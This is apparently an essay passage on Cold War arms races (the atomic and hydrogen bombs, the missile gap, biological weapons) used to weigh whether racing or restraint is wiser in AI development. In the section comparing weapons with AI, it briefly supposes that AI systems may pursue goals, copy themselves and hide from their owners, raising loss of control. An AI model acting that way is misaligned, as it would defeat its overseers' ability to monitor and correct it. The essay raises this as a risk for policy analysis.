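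Stopping the American bomb project in 1942 would probably not have given Hitler the bomb, and continuing it did not burn the atmosphere. The larger regret, if there was one, was starting the nuclear age earlier than necessary. The project also outlasted its original purpose of beating Germany to the bomb. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first American test, and the United States dropped two bombs on Japan in August.

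The physicists were right that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, but because the project was secret, nobody outside it reviewed their work, and they had a strong motive to find the bomb safe. A later mistake suggests that this should worry us. Scientists at Los Alamos spent longer on the calculation for the Castle Bravo test of 1954 than on the one about the atmosphere, but they assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing to the explosion. It contributed so much that the bomb was three times as powerful as they had predicted.

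### Four years alone with the bomb

The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years and six weeks, from the first American test in July 1945 to the first Soviet one in August 1949. According to *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (York, 1975), most American atomic scientists had predicted it would last four or five years, but nearly everyone in government reacted as if the Soviet test were a great surprise.

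The American lead might have lasted longer if the Soviet Union had known less about the bomb. Spies passed on the design of the plutonium bomb, which most likely saved Soviet scientists time, according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*. The United States also shortened its lead by using the bomb. Stalin had authorized a Soviet project in 1942, but he gave it far more resources after Hiroshima, as Windows on Theory's *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* (2023) describes.

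The physicist Niels Bohr proposed bringing the Soviet Union in as a partner to avoid an arms race. Roosevelt was interested, but Churchill blocked the idea. Ord thinks the plan would have given away little, since Soviet spies were already getting the secrets.

The United States used the atomic bomb against Japan within a month of first testing it. It never used the bomb against the Soviet Union, and its monopoly gave it little control over Soviet behavior. In 1948, while the United States was still the only country with the bomb, the Soviet Union backed a communist coup in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin. History News Network describes something like a strategic balance, in which several million Soviet troops in Eastern Europe offset the American bombs.

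The only country with the world's most powerful weapon therefore did not have a decisive strategic advantage. This gives some reason to doubt that a lead in AI would become military domination, but a superintelligence might be able to defeat an army as well as a rival's research program. One democracy's restraint over four years, just after a world war, is also poor evidence of what a dictatorship would do with a larger lead.

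### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test led to a secret argument in Washington about the hydrogen bomb, then called the Super. It would use an atomic bomb to set off a fusion explosion perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the bombs of 1945. In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission asked a committee of scientists, chaired by Oppenheimer, whether the United States should build the Super as fast as possible.

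The committee thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years, but all eight members present opposed an all-out effort. Six wrote that nobody should ever build the bomb, because it might become "a weapon of genocide". The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought other countries could probably detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge.

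The advisers had considered the danger of wrongly holding back. They argued that an American Super would not deter the Soviet Union from building one, and that if Soviet forces used one, the United States could do comparable damage in return with its large stock of atomic bombs.

Teller and other supporters of the Super, including the commissioner Lewis Strauss and Senator Brien McMahon, replied that the Soviets would eventually succeed. They argued that holding back would at best make the United States a second-class power and at worst amount to surrender. President Truman agreed that the country needed the weapon and ordered a major program early in 1950.

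The Soviet Union started its own high-priority program at about the same time. The New York Review of Books reports no evidence that Stalin or his scientists hesitated, so they probably would not have stopped if the United States had renounced its program. In the four-case table, this would have been the case where the rival exploits American restraint.

The physicist Herbert York worked out what might have happened if the United States had held back but kept improving its atomic bombs and studying fusion on a small scale, while the Soviet Union ignored its example.

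*First tests of a true hydrogen bomb, in fact and in York's reconstruction*

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| **What happened** | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| **Most probable result of American restraint** | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| **Worst plausible result** | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |

In both alternatives, the Soviet Union would still have tested a smaller bomb that used some fusion in August 1953. The United States would have detected the test and started a crash program of its own, with better computers and more experimental data than in 1950. Meanwhile, it could have relied on a 500-kiloton atomic bomb, which was probably more powerful than the Soviet device.

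York thinks that without the American test of 1952, a true Soviet hydrogen bomb would probably have come years later than it did. The test showed Soviet scientists that a much better design existed, and its fallout may have given them clues about how the bomb worked.

In the worst plausible alternative, the American test would have come between two months before the Soviet one and five months after it. York concludes that this gap would hardly have mattered, because a country needs several years to go from a first test to a large arsenal, and the United States had more capacity to produce weapons. But by racing, the United States gave up a chance of avoiding the weapon altogether. York puts that chance at much less than even, but he thinks Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who were more interested in arms control than Truman and Stalin, might have reached an agreement if the bomb had come later.

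York's reconstruction benefits from hindsight. In 1949 nobody knew that the first Soviet attempt would be fairly weak, or that the Americans would notice it in time to respond. He also concentrates on the military balance, but a Soviet hydrogen bomb test before the American one might have frightened the United States and its allies much as the first Soviet satellite did in 1957. His claim about what Soviet scientists learned from the American test is partly a guess.

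Still, York gives good reason to think that restraint can do little harm even when a rival exploits it. The regret in this case looks much smaller than the 70 in the four-case table, because the United States already had a powerful deterrent and would have kept doing the research it needed to catch up. In the preface to his 1976 book, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *The Advisors* (2011), York wrote that U.S. policies had made the arms race move substantially faster than American security required.

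### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States, and two months later it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Americans began to fear that the Soviet Union would soon have enough missiles to destroy most US bombers on the ground. US intelligence agencies repeatedly estimated how large the Soviet force would be.

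*American estimates of Soviet ICBM strength around mid-1961*

| Date of estimate | Missiles or launchers |
|---|---|
| **December 1957** | Up to 500 |
| **Early 1960** | 140–200 |
| **June 1961** | 50–100 |
| **September 1961** | 10–25 |

Even the last estimate was somewhat high, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst at the time, later put the true number of Soviet ICBMs at four, when the United States had about forty.

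The agencies knew a lot about Soviet missile tests but almost nothing about how many missiles the Soviet Union was producing or where it was putting them. They would have preferred not to give numbers, but military planners needed some. The analysts therefore based their estimates on what they thought Soviet industry could do and how much Soviet leaders must want the missiles. They also decided that a lack of firm evidence of deployment didn't mean that no missiles had been deployed.

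They made this mistake even without assuming the worst. *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1959), which gave the estimate of 140 to 200 missiles, found no sign of a Soviet crash program. The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented and expected 880 missiles on launchers by mid-1964. The moderate estimate was still at least five times too high.

Soviet leaders decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first ICBMs and develop a better one, according to the September 1961 estimate *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*. Khrushchev hid this by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Robert McNamara became secretary of defense in January 1961 with orders to close the supposed Soviet lead in missiles. In WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, he recalls that he and his deputy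 took three or four weeks to find that the United States was ahead.

By then the United States was building missiles quickly, and it kept building them. In a 1967 speech, *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara listed 1,000 Minuteman launchers on land and 656 missile launchers on submarines. He said security required the country to assume a "worst plausible case" about its enemy. That assumption is sensible if the enemy's plans are fixed, but if the enemy responds to the buildup, preparing for the worst case can help bring it about.

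Belfield thinks the false alarm brought the ICBM buildup forward by about five years and may have contributed to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even. The first claim is plausible but hard to prove, since the United States would have built some missiles anyway, and the second is more speculative.

The Soviet Union did eventually build a huge missile force, with about 1,500 ICBM launchers by late 1972. This time American analysts made the opposite mistake and underestimated how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missiles, according to the CIA's *Intentions and Capabilities*. But the Soviet leaders were trying to match a force that the Americans had built partly because of a threat that didn't exist. That weakens the argument an advocate of racing could make that the American buildup of the early 1960s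 was merely premature.

### A renunciation that the Soviet Union exploited

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, and his administration destroyed its stocks and ended the program. The two superpowers signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972. The treaty had no provision for inspections, and the Soviet Union then secretly ran the largest biological weapons program in history.

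On the evidence so far, the United States lost little by holding back on biological weapons. The Soviet Union never used its program to dominate the United States, which had thousands of nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. An American program might not have made the country safer, because it would have given Soviet leaders another reason to expand theirs, and stockpiling more germs would not have protected Americans from an epidemic.

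The program still created a serious danger for everyone. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. If a contagious disease had escaped instead, it might have spread around the world, whatever the United States had decided about its own weapons.

Belfield writes that Soviet leaders cheated on the treaty partly because they believed the United States was ahead in genetics and assumed it would cheat too. Nixon had in fact ended the American program, but Soviet leaders had no way to check, so his restraint didn't reassure them. Inspections of laboratories in both countries might have exposed the Soviet cheating and, by showing that the United States was complying, removed part of the reason for it.

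### How far the comparison with AI goes

These episodes are few, and Belfield chose several of them because they were mistaken races. He also mentions underestimates of rivals, such as an American prediction that the Soviet Union would need a decade to build an atomic bomb. A different selection of episodes could make rivals look more dangerous.

The record also includes only races that people survived. If there had been five such races, each with a 20% chance of ending civilization, the chance of surviving all five would still have been about one in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). So the absence of a catastrophe is not good evidence that racing was safe.

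The weapons differed from AI in ways that affect both mistakes. A hydrogen bomb doesn't help to design a better one, which is partly why York could expect the United States to start late and catch up. Some people say that a country that fell behind in AI could never do the same. Bombs and missiles also don't pursue goals, copy themselves or hide from their owners, so we can't use their history to estimate how likely a loss of control is. Physicists understood the forces involved well enough to calculate whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, but nobody can do a similar calculation for a superintelligence.

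Having a fallback matters for AI too. Restraint on hydrogen and biological weapons was a tolerable risk for the United States because its other weapons could still deter an attack. The nearest equivalent for AI is probably the American advantage in computing power, which could make up for a moderate Chinese lead in research, much as the stock of atomic bombs could have made up for a late hydrogen bomb. But that advantage might be worth very little against a superintelligence, in which case York's reassuring result would no longer apply.

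Misjudging a rival could do at least as much harm with AI as it did with missiles. In the earlier example where AI had an even chance of being uncontrollable, racing looked slightly better to a government that saw a 60% chance of its rival exploiting restraint. If the true chance were only 10%, the expected regret would be about 41 for racing and 8 for restraint, so a sixfold overestimate would lead the government to race when restraint was much the better choice. By Ellsberg's figure, the early 1960 estimate of Soviet missiles was at least 35 times too high.

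The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* explains that aerial and satellite photographs helped to correct that error. In 1961, better information showed that the United States had been racing mostly in response to its own mistaken estimates. Satellite images can also reveal large data centers, but not how good an unreleased model is or whether a company is trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors, informants and scientific contacts would matter more for AI than they did for missiles. Better information won't always calm a race, though. Some formal models suggest that two close rivals become more reckless when each knows how far along the other is.
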